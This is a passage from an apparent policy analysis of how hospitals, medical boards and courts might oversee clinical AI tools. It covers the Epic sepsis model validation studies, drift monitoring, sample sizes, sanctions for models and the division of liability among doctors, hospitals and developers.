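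Specialty boards separately check whether doctors still qualify for certification. *Standards for Continuing Certification*, from the boards' umbrella organization, ABMS, requires each board to make this decision at least every five years. Family doctors can answer 25 questions a quarter until they reach 300, and they also need 200 credits of continuing education over five years, according to LAFP, a family physicians' association.

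Hospitals often do the ongoing reviews badly. In 2025, the medical-staff standards that Joint Commission surveyors most often marked hospitals down on included those for having a review process, collecting the data and using it (Joint Commission, 2026). A hospital that applies its system for doctors to AI tools may therefore carry over one of that system's weakest parts.

### Carrying the system over to software

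Bressman and colleagues propose yearly retests and hospital AI committees that can switch a tool off. Local validation, which means testing a tool on patients at the site where it will be used, would serve the same purpose as the closer review a doctor undergoes after being granted a new privilege.

The yearly test for a locked predictive model should use recent local cases. Yearly retesting makes sense for doctors because they forget things and fall behind, but a locked model doesn't change. It would get the same score on the same questions every year, even if it had become much less accurate on the hospital's current patients. An LLM needs a test with each new version, even if the yearly test isn't due.

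A tool may be hard to switch off if staff have come to depend on it, even though software has no right to a hearing. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) would ideally have tested an old and a new sepsis alarm silently side by side, but the hospitals needed a working alarm for patient care. Before a committee approves a sepsis alarm, it should therefore decide how nurses will screen for sepsis without it.

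### What local checks found in the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis score in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the score on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. They reported two measures that a committee would need to understand.

The first is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

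Sensitivity, the share of true cases that set off an alert, depends on the alert threshold, unlike the AUC. At the threshold the researchers used, sensitivity was 33%. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct. The model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in just 183 stays, or about 38 stays with an alert for each patient it might have helped.

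Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that matters less to patients.

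Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 emergency and hospital visits in four health systems, and it outperformed the first version at every site and every threshold. For the comparison below, they set each site's threshold so that the alarm detected 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
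|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The same score meant different things in different hospitals. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had far more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The two academic referral centers, Michigan and Oregon, had the lowest AUCs. Their patients are sicker and more often develop sepsis days after they arrive, which is harder to predict. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

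Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the alarm caught, because it leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the second version is unreliable in that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases.

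Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the model silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, before deciding whether to use it. On the same patients, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied. A committee therefore has to choose a definition of sepsis before it can compare its own result with the vendor's.

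Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared two ways of measuring a sepsis model's accuracy. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies keep only each patient's highest one. By that method, the model's AUC at Tufts Medicine in Boston was 0.86. When the researchers checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers simulated eight-hour silencing at Tufts, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can suppress a later correct one. The model would probably have done better if Tufts had adjusted it to its own patients.

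None of these studies measured whether the alarm saved lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organizations still had the first.

### UW Health's committee

The American Medical Association recommends three levels of AI governance in a health system: executives who are accountable for it, councils that review tools, and specialists who know what their own departments need (Justice (2025), in *To implement health AI, first decide who’s accountable*, describes the model). UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, had built something similar by 2022. It began with a separate working group for each tool, but nobody had an overview of all the tools in use. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, explain how a request now proceeds:

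1. The person who wants the tool fills in the first part of an intake form.
2. A central committee, whose members include clinicians, data scientists and ethics experts, discusses the proposed use.
3. If the committee supports the idea, it appoints a sub-committee for that tool, which completes the form.
4. The sub-committee tests the tool on UW Health's own data, for all patients and for particular demographic groups. It looks at accuracy, but also at the number of alarms, the cost and what staff will do in response.
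5. Once the tool is in use, the sub-committee keeps meeting for years to check its performance.
6. UW Health updates, replaces or retires the tool when the evidence or the need changes.

At the time of the article, the system had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one rejection before use. One of the retired tools predicted busy days in an emergency department so that the hospital could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its normal staffing and no longer needed the forecast. An annual accuracy test would not have shown that the tool had become unnecessary, because the model still worked.

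Liao and colleagues work at the institutions they describe, and they report no results for patients. They admit that the committee may not know about AI built into a larger product if the vendor doesn't sell it as an algorithm. The committee also doesn't necessarily oversee FDA-approved software that UW Health can't modify, such as a retinal image reader, if its performance is already well documented. Skipping review saves work, but Epic's results suggest that good figures from elsewhere are a weak reason to skip a local check, and a hospital can still stop using a product it can't modify.

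### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

Relatively few health systems have governance this developed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*. On September 17, 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance for the rest, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* (CHAI, 2025). It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, staff training and reports of safety problems.

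Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will adjust or validate it on patients like the hospital's own. Once the tool is in use, the hospital should check it more often if it influences clinical decisions than if it only helps with paperwork. The vendor and the hospital should have a way to tell each other about updates and faults, since an update might call for an unscheduled check.

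The guidance sets no minimum accuracy and no fixed schedule. This lets a small hospital do what it can afford, but a hospital could follow the guidance and still keep using a poor sepsis alarm.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification that builds on the guidance, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). CHAI had released detailed playbooks the week before. The certification covers a hospital's procedures and does not validate any AI product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It is closer to accrediting a hospital than to granting a doctor privileges. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced that it was the first to earn the certification. The announcement describes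 oversight, training and monitoring but gives no accuracy figures for any tool.

### Drift

Even a well-run approval is little evidence of how a tool will perform two years later, because performance can change as patients, practice or the software change. This is called drift. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists new laboratory equipment and changes in how a hospital codes diagnoses as causes, and adds that models built before COVID-19 behaved unpredictably once the pandemic began. It also says that nobody systematically reevaluates most of the clinical AI tools now in use. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites research by Dolin and colleagues, who found that only about 9% of FDA-approved health care AI models had a plan for monitoring after release. Drift isn't always fast, though. Dutta and colleagues looked for it week by week over five and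 a half months and found none.

A committee can decide in advance how much drift it will tolerate. *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample plan with quarterly reviews. Under that plan, the hospital must revalidate the tool if its AUC falls below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10%.

A tool that works can appear to be failing. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe how clinicians who act on a warning may prevent the outcome that the model predicted. Suppose 125 patients are heading for a cardiac arrest and an alarm flags 100 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. If staff prevent half of the flagged arrests, the records will show 75 arrests, of which the alarm caught 50. Its sensitivity now appears to be 67% because the prevented arrests are not counted, and a committee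 might switch off an alarm that was helping patients. A developer who retrained the model on those records could also teach it that such patients are at low risk.

Sepsis alerts can cause the opposite error, making a tool look more accurate than it is. Researchers often count a case only if the patient had cultures taken and received antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the second version look more accurate, though sepsis rates at their sites did not change after its introduction. Running the tool for periods without showing its alerts would avoid both errors, but patients would go without the alarm during those periods. Ansari and colleagues turn to causal inference, a set of statistical methods that estimate what would have happened without treatment.

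### When an update needs new approval

In a predetermined change control plan, the developer lists the changes it intends to make to a device, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The developer can then make any change that fits the plan without a new submission, but must document it. A plan might let a company retrain a sepsis model on data from newer patients, provided that sensitivity on a reserved set of cases stays above 80%. Extending the model to children would fall outside this plan and could need a new review.

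These plans leave much of the problem to hospitals. They apply only to devices that go through FDA review, and hospitals adopted Epic's score without FDA review. An update may also improve a tool's average performance across many hospitals in the developer's tests but make the tool worse at one of them.

The rules for doctors suggest which updates a hospital might review again. A surgeon needs closer review when taking up a new operation, but not when getting better at an old one. By the same reasoning, a tool given a new task or a new group of patients should go back to the committee. The comparison fails when a new version does the same task with a different kind of model, as Epic's second version does. For a change that large, the hospital should review the update as if it were a new tool and run it silently first, as Mass General Brigham did. For a small correction, the hospital could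 run both versions on a few thousand stored records and have a clinician look at the patients whose results changed.

All this depends on the vendor giving notice of updates and keeping the old version available while the hospital tests the new one. Hospitals should get both promises in the contract. Otherwise, the vendor may soon replace the version they approved with one they haven't tested.

### How many patients a check needs

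Even a hospital with a good committee may have too few patients to notice a problem. Suppose a sepsis alarm had a sensitivity of *p*₀ at approval and the committee wants to know if it has fallen to *p*₁. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about this many true cases:

*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

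Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes 137 sepsis cases. If 2% of patients have sepsis, the hospital must follow about 6,850 patients to find them. In Dutta's study, Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. At that rate, one hospital would need about 15 months to reach 137 cases.

| Fall in sensitivity | Sepsis cases needed | Patients, if 2% have sepsis | Time for a hospital with nine cases a month |
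|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 36 | 1,800 | 4 months |
| 80% to 70% | 137 | 6,850 | 15 months |
| 80% to 75% | 530 | 26,500 | Almost 5 years |

During those 15 months, the alarm would miss about 14 more patients than it would have at its original sensitivity. The calculation also assumes that the committee knows the original 80% exactly. If that figure came from a similar sample, the committee would need about 290 cases in each period, according to the formula used earlier for supervised pilots. The time needed to collect enough cases also depends on the definition used. Under the one Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, the two small hospitals had only 19 cases combined, so they would need more than three years to reach 137 even if they pooled their cases.

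A quarterly accuracy check at a small hospital would therefore detect only a very large drop in accuracy. The hospital can learn more from the alert rate, because the calculation includes every patient and nobody has to establish who had sepsis. By the same formula, about 255 patients are enough to detect a rise in the share of patients flagged from 18% to 25%, and each of those two hospitals sees that many in about eight days. A change in the alert rate doesn't prove that the alarm has become less accurate, since the patients may be sicker, but the committee can use it to decide when to investigate.

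Hospitals can also pool their results. Twenty hospitals with nine cases a month each would reach 137 cases in a little over three weeks, soon enough to catch a bad update that affected them all. Pooling is much worse at finding a fault at one hospital. If sensitivity fell to 40% there and stayed at 80% at the other nineteen, the pooled average would still be 78%.

The Joint Commission has already faced this problem with doctors who rarely work at a particular hospital. It lets the hospital add results from another institution where the doctor has the same privileges, but the hospital must still collect its own. Telemedicine rules go further and let a small hospital rely on a distant hospital's decision to credential a doctor who treats patients by video, if the small hospital reports harmful events and complaints back. A rural hospital could rely on a larger one's validation of an AI tool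 on similar terms, but it would need to set its own alert threshold because thresholds varied widely among Wong's four sites.

Vendors are well placed to pool results because they already deal with every hospital that uses their product. But they could lose sales by publishing poor results, so an independent body should receive the data as well.

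## Complaints, discipline and liability

A hospital that finds a fault in an AI tool can stop using it, but it cannot stop anyone else from using it. A state medical board can bar a doctor from practicing anywhere in the state, and it usually acts on a complaint. Boards can punish doctors, but patients have to sue for compensation.

### How a board handles a complaint

According to the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), the board received 9,707 complaints in the year to June 2025, when it had about 155,000 active licensees. Staff in its complaint unit closed 7,584 cases without an investigation and sent 1,012 to investigators, who gather records and ask a practicing doctor to judge the care. Investigators referred the strongest cases, 445 that year, to the state attorney general, whose lawyers present them to an administrative judge unless the doctor settles.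 A panel of board members makes the final decision. Some of the 445 cases began as complaints in earlier years, but the figures suggest that about one complaint in 20 reaches the attorney general.

Many complaints fail for reasons that have little to do with the doctor's care. The staff closed 1,601 for insufficient evidence and 1,439 because the person who complained did not respond. Another 1,586 were outside the board's jurisdiction. A complaint about a chatbot would probably be outside it too, because boards license people and have no direct authority over software.

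A board can reprimand or fine a doctor, or impose probation with conditions, such as a chaperone at certain examinations. It can also restrict, suspend or revoke the doctor's license, and can suspend it before a hearing if patients are in immediate danger.

Serious sanctions go into the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that opened in 1990. Boards and hospitals must report certain actions against a doctor, and insurers must report every malpractice payment they make on a doctor's behalf. Hospitals must check the register when they appoint a doctor and at least every two years afterwards. Patients cannot look up their doctor in it.

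### How often boards discipline doctors

Public Citizen, a consumer group, uses the register's anonymous data to compare the boards. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, Oshel and Steinbrook (2024) count only actions that clearly affect a doctor's ability to practice, such as suspensions and restrictions. They leave out probation because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable. Boards took 1,196 serious actions in 2023, down from 1,489 in 2017, though the pandemic may explain part of the fall. From 2021 to 2023, they averaged 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors.

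Ohio's rate was 1.82 and neighboring Indiana's was 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook attribute the whole difference to the boards, assuming that doctors are equally likely to deserve discipline in every state. That is a little too strong, because many doctors hold licenses in states where they don't live, which lowers the rate there. In California, 18% of licensees have an address outside the state. But this could hardly explain an elevenfold gap, and the gap has lasted. In The Hospitalist's figures for 2019 to 2021, Ohio was already near the top at 1.61 and Indiana near the bottom at 0.28. Oshel blamed weak enforcement, boards dominated by physicians and inadequate budgets.

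Serious discipline is also rare compared with the amount of harm. The boards together now take about 1,250 serious actions a year. Oshel and Steinbrook cite a federal study estimating that 59,000 hospitalized Medicare patients suffered a preventable injury in one month of 2008, though most of the mistakes behind those injuries would not justify suspending anyone.

Medical boards often act only after another body has. The Texas Medical Board's *TMB Disciplines 33 Physicians at March Meeting* (2025) lists 12 orders that followed peer review or another state's action, more than for any other reason, and eight that concerned the standard of care. Boards' workload is also growing. In North Carolina, the number of investigations opened each year has risen by more than 70% since 2020, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 NC Medical Board Annual Report* (2026).

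An AI board that waited for complaints would have these weaknesses and one more, because patients may not know that software took part in the decision. The board could instead start from data reported by companies. The Cicero Institute's model bill would require companies to report deaths, serious harm, failures to pass a patient on to a human, and material near misses. No doctor has to report that much to a medical board, but the state would depend on companies to report honestly.

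Funding may be a harder problem. California's board spends about $60 million a year on enforcement, mostly from doctors' renewal fees. The Cicero bill would also fund its regulator from fees, but a state might have ten licensed AI companies instead of 155,000 doctors. Unless the fees were very high or the legislature kept paying, the regulator would then be too small to investigate a large developer.

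### Sanctions for a model

The sanctions in the Cicero bill resemble those that Bressman and colleagues propose, but also include fines and reprimands. Neither proposal has much detail on how each sanction would work in practice, so the table lists some plausible versions.

| Sanction | For a doctor | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | Another doctor reviews a sample of charts | Clinicians approve every decision again, and no new sites may join |
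| Restriction | No surgery | No blood thinners, or no patients with kidney disease |
| Compulsory fix | A training course | A new version that passes a test built from the failed cases |
| Suspension | The doctor stops practicing | Every site switches the model off or returns to an earlier version |
| Revocation | The doctor loses the license | The company leaves the market and hands over its records |

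Probation could work better for software than it does for doctors. A medical board can rarely tell whether a chaperone was in the room, but a regulator can check a software log to see whether a clinician approved each prescription and how long the approval took. Compulsory fixes should also be more effective than compulsory courses, because a doctor can complete a course without changing how they practise, whereas a regulator can test the new version of the software on the cases the old one failed. The regulator would also need to test it on cases the developer had never seen, since the developer could otherwise fix only the known failures.

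A reprimand would achieve less. Doctors dislike having one on their record, but a model cannot be embarrassed, and a company may not care unless customers find out. This is a reason for a public register of disciplined systems. The Data Bank withholds doctors' names from the public partly to protect their privacy, which is not a concern for software. Each entry would have to name the version and the underlying model, since a fault in a base model could affect other products built on it. It should also name the company's owners, who could otherwise relaunch a banned product under a new name.

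Under the Cicero bill, companies would keep a copy of every version of their algorithm for two years so that the state could replay what happened. But the rule exempts parts the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose LLM, and that may be the part that failed. Two years may also be too short, because a patient could sue within the state's malpractice deadline after the company had lawfully deleted the evidence. The bill does take that deadline into account for insurance, requiring companies to carry coverage for claims that arrive after they close, lasting for the deadline plus one year.

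The bill may also weaken discipline of doctors. Its ban on restrictions by other licensing boards covers disciplinary action that limits "reliance upon" a licensed AI service. A medical board could still judge a doctor's "independent professional conduct", but the two clauses support opposite conclusions when a doctor accepts bad AI advice without checking it. The doctor would argue that relying on the service was lawful, while the board would argue that failing to check the advice was the doctor's own misconduct.

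### What discipline adds to a recall

For medical devices, the nearest thing to discipline is a recall, in which the company corrects the product or takes it off the market. For software, the correction may be a patch. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a device is likely to cause serious injury or death.

A large advantage of a recall over state discipline is that it covers the whole country. If states disciplined models as unevenly as they discipline doctors, a version suspended in Ohio might still be in use with patients in Indiana.

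Discipline can address problems that a recall usually doesn't. It could cover products that the FDA does not treat as devices, and a regulator could punish a company for hiding errors even after fixing them. The regulator could also leave a product on sale under closer supervision, whereas a recall would require changing or withdrawing it. The FDA can impose some conditions of this kind on the devices it authorizes, so a separate disciplinary system adds less for those products and most for unregulated tools or agents that make decisions by themselves.

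### Withdrawing a model that patients rely on

Suppose a state suspends an agent that renews prescriptions for 50,000 people, each with a 90-day supply. About 555 of them would run out of medicine every day. If a doctor needed five minutes for each renewal, replacing the agent would take about 46 hours of doctors' time a day.

An immediate shutdown could therefore do more harm than the fault. If the faulty agent would seriously injure one patient in 2,000 during the next round of renewals, it would injure 25 people. If running out of medicine would seriously injure one in 500, switching the agent off without a replacement would injure 100. The comparison changes once other care is available, or if the fault affects only one drug, because the regulator could then bar the agent from renewing that drug and let it continue renewing the others.

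The Cicero bill requires each company to have an approved plan for insolvency, loss of its license or leaving the market. The company must transfer all patient data within 72 hours to a custodian named in advance, and it must set aside money for the transfer. Many doctors' practices don't have to do this much. But the detailed requirements are about data and insurance, and none requires the company to arrange for clinicians to take over its patients' care. A better plan would list those clinicians and how many patients they could take each day. The regulator could then limit the company to the number of patients those clinicians could absorb, though this would restrict the service most in places with few doctors.

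### A missed diagnosis and three defendants

Discipline protects future patients, while liability determines who pays when someone has already been injured. American courts have so far had few chances to decide who pays when AI is involved. The following invented case uses real legal rules.

A 52-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness. An AI tool reads her record and rates a blood clot in the lung as unlikely. The doctor agrees and sends her home without a scan. Two days later the clot permanently damages her heart.

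To win a malpractice claim against the doctor, she would need an expert to testify that a reasonably careful doctor would have ordered the scan. According to a legal analysis of eight scenarios described in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, an older AuntMinnie article, doctors would face liability only if they departed from the standard of care. If her symptoms clearly called for a scan, the tool's advice would be a weak defense. If most careful doctors would have sent her home anyway, she would lose, even though the tool was wrong. The cases in between are harder, and their outcomes may change over time, because relying on a tool can become the standard of care once careful doctors routinely do it.

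She would also have to show that the mistake caused the damage. In many states, that means showing that prompt treatment would more likely than not have prevented it. If treatment works in only 40% of such cases, she would get nothing in those states, while others would let her claim for the lost chance.

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. But many emergency doctors are contractors, so an injured patient might need to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example by buying the AI tool without testing it or ignoring a report that it missed clots. A hospital that monitors its tools creates records that the patient's lawyer would ask for, which could discourage monitoring. Courts could counter this by treating a failure to test as evidence of negligence.

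The developer may be the hardest to sue. She could argue that the tool's design was defective or that its warnings were inadequate, but she would run into several obstacles:

- A court may still not treat software as a product, though in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's death.
- Since the developer usually has to warn only the doctor, telling doctors that the tool misses some clots may be enough.
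- A missed diagnosis is not necessarily a defect. A tool that detects 95% of clots misses one in 20 when it works exactly as designed. She would need to find a fault, such as an ignored blood test, or show that a better design was feasible.
- Federal law blocks most state claims over devices that went through premarket approval, as the Supreme Court ruled in 2008. The 510(k) clearance that most AI devices have usually gives no such protection.

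Contracts can make it harder to hold developers liable. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court, over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Almost every developer of decision support could write the same clause. If other courts follow this reasoning, leaving the final decision to a doctor will protect the developer from lawsuits whether or not the doctor can catch the tool's mistakes.

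Other courts have been more willing to examine how software shapes a doctor's decisions. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that the confusing design of an electronic record had delayed a patient's monitoring after surgery. That software did not give AI advice, but an AI tool that shows a warning only on its third screen would be open to a similar claim. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. That may be true of AI in general, but there are still too few decisions to say whether it is true of clinical advice that a doctor could have rejected.

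The patient can sue all three, and the defendants may then argue about how much each owes. Some developers' contracts contain indemnification clauses, in which the customer promises to cover the developer's losses. The patient can still sue the developer, but the hospital or practice may have to pay.

If an insurer paid a settlement on a doctor's behalf, the Data Bank would record it, and every hospital that later considered hiring the doctor would see it. A payment by the developer would not create an entry for the tool. Even after a hundred doctors had such settlements on their records, a hospital could buy the software without knowing about any of the payments.

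### What mock jurors think

Since few cases reach a verdict, researchers have asked the public to judge hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. The AI recommended either the standard drug dose or an unusual one. Participants were most lenient toward doctors who accepted advice to give standard care. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no comparable protection.

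Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 people about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, about 73% sided with the patient. The pattern for lung cancer was similar.

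These results would reassure the emergency doctor somewhat, because the tool also missed the clot. They are more worrying for doctors whose tools raise many false alarms. A sensible doctor would have overruled most of the first Epic sepsis model's alerts at Michigan, and any one of those decisions could look reckless in court. Bernstein and colleagues found that telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the blame. A hospital that knows its own false-alarm rate could therefore help its doctors in court.

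Real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But doctors act on what they expect juries to do. If they believe that overruling the software carries more legal risk than following it, they will overrule it less often, including when it is wrong.

### The medical boards' position

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under this guidance, the physician is "ultimately responsible" for using AI and should answer for any harm, and medical boards should examine the doctor more closely as the tool's work comes closer to practicing medicine.

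Doctors who follow AI advice should be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may breach the standard of care even if the patient does well. If they depart from the advice, they should record the reason, which should generally be that following it would fall below the standard of care. When nobody can trace how the tool reached its answer, the doctor should still offer a "reasonable interpretation" of it.

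This is clear and gives doctors a reason to check the tool's advice. But it also requires them to interpret the model, which they may be unable to do, because any interpretation of a model that nobody understands is partly a guess. Doctors who agree with the tool must give a rationale, while those who disagree have the heavier duty of making a written record and reaching something close to a finding that the tool's advice was substandard.

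Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected that the guidance made the physician "solely liable", Law360 reported. That goes further than the text, which says "ultimately responsible". This wording does not exclude a claim against the developer, and the FSMB cannot decide who pays damages. JD Supra notes that the guidance is nonbinding and that vendors' liability remains unsettled. The FSMB also suggested that boards review how their states define the practice of medicine, so that they can oversee those who provide care, "human or otherwise". That could eventually bring an AI agent under a board's authority.

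A month later, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, left the question more open. It argues that when AI contributes to a wrong diagnosis, boards will have to investigate the training data, the program and the doctor's part in the decision before they can tell who was responsible. This is fairer to the doctor, but few boards have anyone who could examine the training data or the program.

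### Liability by autonomy or by control

Bressman and colleagues would shift liability from the clinician and the hospital toward the developer as the AI acts more independently. In the missed clot case, the tool only advised, so the claim would mainly be against the doctor and the hospital. If an AI agent had sent the patient home without a doctor's involvement, the claim would be against the developer.

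The scale is easy to apply at its two ends. In the middle, it gives developers a reason to describe a product as advisory even when doctors accept nearly everything it recommends. A doctor formally controls the decision, but has very little real control with only 90 seconds to approve an answer.

The AMA's brief of October 29, 2026, handles this better in principle, because it divides responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when much of how a tool is built and deployed is outside their control. The AMA also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses in the brief, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms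 patients*. The developer would bear most of the responsibility if it knew that the tool was weak at detecting clots in younger patients and did not say so. The doctor would bear most of it if they had seen a swollen leg, a common sign of a clot, and left it out of the record. This approach would make cases expensive, because lawyers would have to establish what each party knew and could have done, and a patient with a modest claim may not find a lawyer willing to take it.

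Two weeks later, Bettelheim reports, the AMA went further and asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible if they required doctors to use a product and it led to a harmful error.

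The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when a hospital requires them to use the tool and they cannot check the information it relied on. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor could not reasonably have discovered the problem.

But a shield moves the loss to the patient unless someone else has to pay. If a state protected the doctor and left the obstacles to suing developers in place, the woman with the damaged heart might have no one she could sue successfully. Compulsory insurance would not help her, because an insurer pays only when its customer is liable. The words "as intended" could also leave almost no doctors protected. Most decision-support software is intended for doctors who review its advice independently, so a developer could argue that any doctor who missed the error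 had not used it as intended.

The AMA represents the physicians it wants to protect, and the other groups also look after their members. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring, Bettelheim writes. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

### The Cicero bill's limit on damages

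The Cicero bill would remove some of the obstacles to suing over services that need a license, which is probably its greatest benefit to patients. A licensed company would owe a duty to any patient who reasonably relied on its AI for a health decision, and a court would compare the AI's care with that of a reasonable human clinician. The patient would not have to prove that software is a product or that its design is defective.

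In return, the bill limits what some of them can recover. During the provisional period, a company in "substantial compliance" with the act would pay non-economic damages, such as those for pain or disability, only up to a cap set by each state. The cap would not apply to lost earnings or medical costs, or to any damages if the company had been grossly negligent or reckless.

Suppose a retired man loses his sight because an agent missed an eye disease. His medical costs are $150,000 and a jury values his suffering at $750,000. With a $250,000 cap on non-economic damages, he would receive $400,000 instead of $900,000. Someone with a high salary would lose a smaller share, because lost earnings are uncapped. Many states already limit non-economic damages in claims against doctors, and a company facing unlimited awards might never enter the market. But the cap would apply when least is known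 about the product's safety, and patients injured during that period would bear some of the losses themselves.

Insurance could run out too. The bill requires coverage similar to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients, and gives $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example. That may be enough for one doctor, but if a faulty update injured 1,000 people, $3 million would come to $3,000 each. The company would also have to post a bond, but the minimum is $50,000.

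The approaches would give different answers in the case of the missed clot:

| Approach | If the tool advised a doctor | If an agent sent the patient home alone |
|---|---|---|
| FSMB guidance | The doctor | No clear answer |
| Bressman and colleagues | Mainly the doctor and the hospital | The developer |
| AMA brief | Whoever had the information and power to prevent the error | Probably the developer, and the hospital if it chose or configured the agent badly |
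| Cicero bill | Existing law, plus the company if the tool needed a license | The licensed company, with a possible cap on damages |

Dividing liability according to how much control each party had is the fairest of these options when a doctor is involved. For an agent that works alone, making the developer liable is simpler and nearly as fair, because nobody else could have caught the mistake in time.

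### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make it easier to bring claims against developers over products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, even when the customer uses it over the internet. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely.

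A developer remains responsible for updates it controls and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool outside the developer's control and puts it into service can become liable as a manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a sepsis model on its own would have to consider this risk. Contracts cannot take away the patient's rights, so a license that leaves every medical decision to the doctor would not by itself defeat a claim, although such a license did in Alabama.

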